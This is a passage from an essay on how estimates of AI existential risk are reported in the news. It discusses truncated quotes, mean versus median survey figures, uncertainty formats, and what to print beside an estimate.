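Reports also drop parts of an estimate, such as the "more than" that one outlet cut from Hubinger's figure. A summary line in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) contains no probability, only a warning that AI "could" exterminate humanity within the decade. "Could" fits a risk of one in ten or one in a billion equally well. Axios printed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% in full but described Elon Musk's estimate as "as high as 20%", which gives only the upper end. It also listed Dario Amodei's 25% alongside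 these extinction estimates, although his figure is for things going "really, really badly".

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An editor could use either figure in a headline as "AI researchers' estimate" without misquoting anyone, and readers wouldn't know that the mean was about three times the median.

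### Applying the experiments to AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people the same AI risk estimate as a number, a range and a curve. Recent studies of how people respond to AI risk vary other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about different harms on 1,063 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) studied how doomsday narratives affect concern about present harms. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared different kinds of risk information about chatbots' health answers.

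Applying the older results to AI therefore means assuming that people treat an expert panel's guess about a future catastrophe like an official statistic or a climate forecast. This assumption has some support, because the effects on trust were similar for unemployment, tigers and global warming, and the curves people imagined were similar for outcomes and probabilities. At least one of the ranges was also wide, running from 17,000 to 215,000, which is almost 13 times as large.

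But the top of the running case's range is a hundred times the bottom, and all its values are so small that many readers may treat them as zero. Official statistics also come from an agency that counts or samples something. Readers who learn that a range comes entirely from judgment might trust it much less, or they might be more willing to accept its width. The people who publish AI risk estimates often have a stake in the outcome, and readers may suspect them of exaggerating or playing down the danger.

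### What to print beside an estimate

Each format invites different mistakes, and some have a remedy that researchers have tested, though on other subjects.

| Format | Likely mistake | What may help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Thinking that the experts are surer than they are | A numerical range | Readers noticed the uncertainty, with little loss of trust (van der Bles and colleagues) |
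| Credible interval | Imagining the wrong curve | A best estimate or a simple graphic | A best estimate made a bell shape more common, and graphics reduced the variation between readers (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2015) |
| Credible interval | Taking a wide range for a less reliable one | The probability that the range is right | Most people then judged the wide range more certain (a study that Løhre and colleagues cite) |
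| Credal interval | Imagining a curve, or choosing the end that suits the reader | A sentence on how to read the range | This reduced wishful readings of ambiguous ranges (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017), but credal intervals seem untested |
| Full curve | Mistaking severity for probability, or disagreement for doubt | A label that says what the curve is a distribution of | Apparently untested |

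Naming the statistic would prevent some of the confusion in news coverage. An editor who sees "mean 16.2%, median 5%" at least knows there are two answers. The experiments don't show whether ordinary readers would understand the difference, and even a careful reader may need to be told why the mean of a skewed distribution is so much higher than the median.

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind their estimates, not to stop publishing them. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an explanation. This should make it easier for readers to discount a guess, but whether they would do so is untested, as is the authority that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to bare numbers.

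Plotting the risk tolerance on the same chart as the estimate seems useful, because regulators care whether the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. But the tolerance can be hard to see on a linear scale. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 0.05% over five years, so on a chart like MIT's, with 25% drawn 25 centimetres from zero, it would be half a millimetre from zero. A logarithmic scale would make the tolerance easier to see, but it would also make a risk of 20% look close to one of 2%, which could mislead readers unused to such scales.

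In the running case, the panel could combine these additions in a short statement: "Our mean estimate is 1.6 in 10,000 a year. We are 90% confident that the true risk is between 6 in a million and 6 in 10,000, and we see a 36% chance that it exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. These figures come from expert judgment, because no such catastrophe has happened." A panel with only a credal interval could write only the last sentence. Most of the additions with the best evidence behind them require a distribution, so this panel, which claims the least, has the fewest tested ways to explain its judgment.
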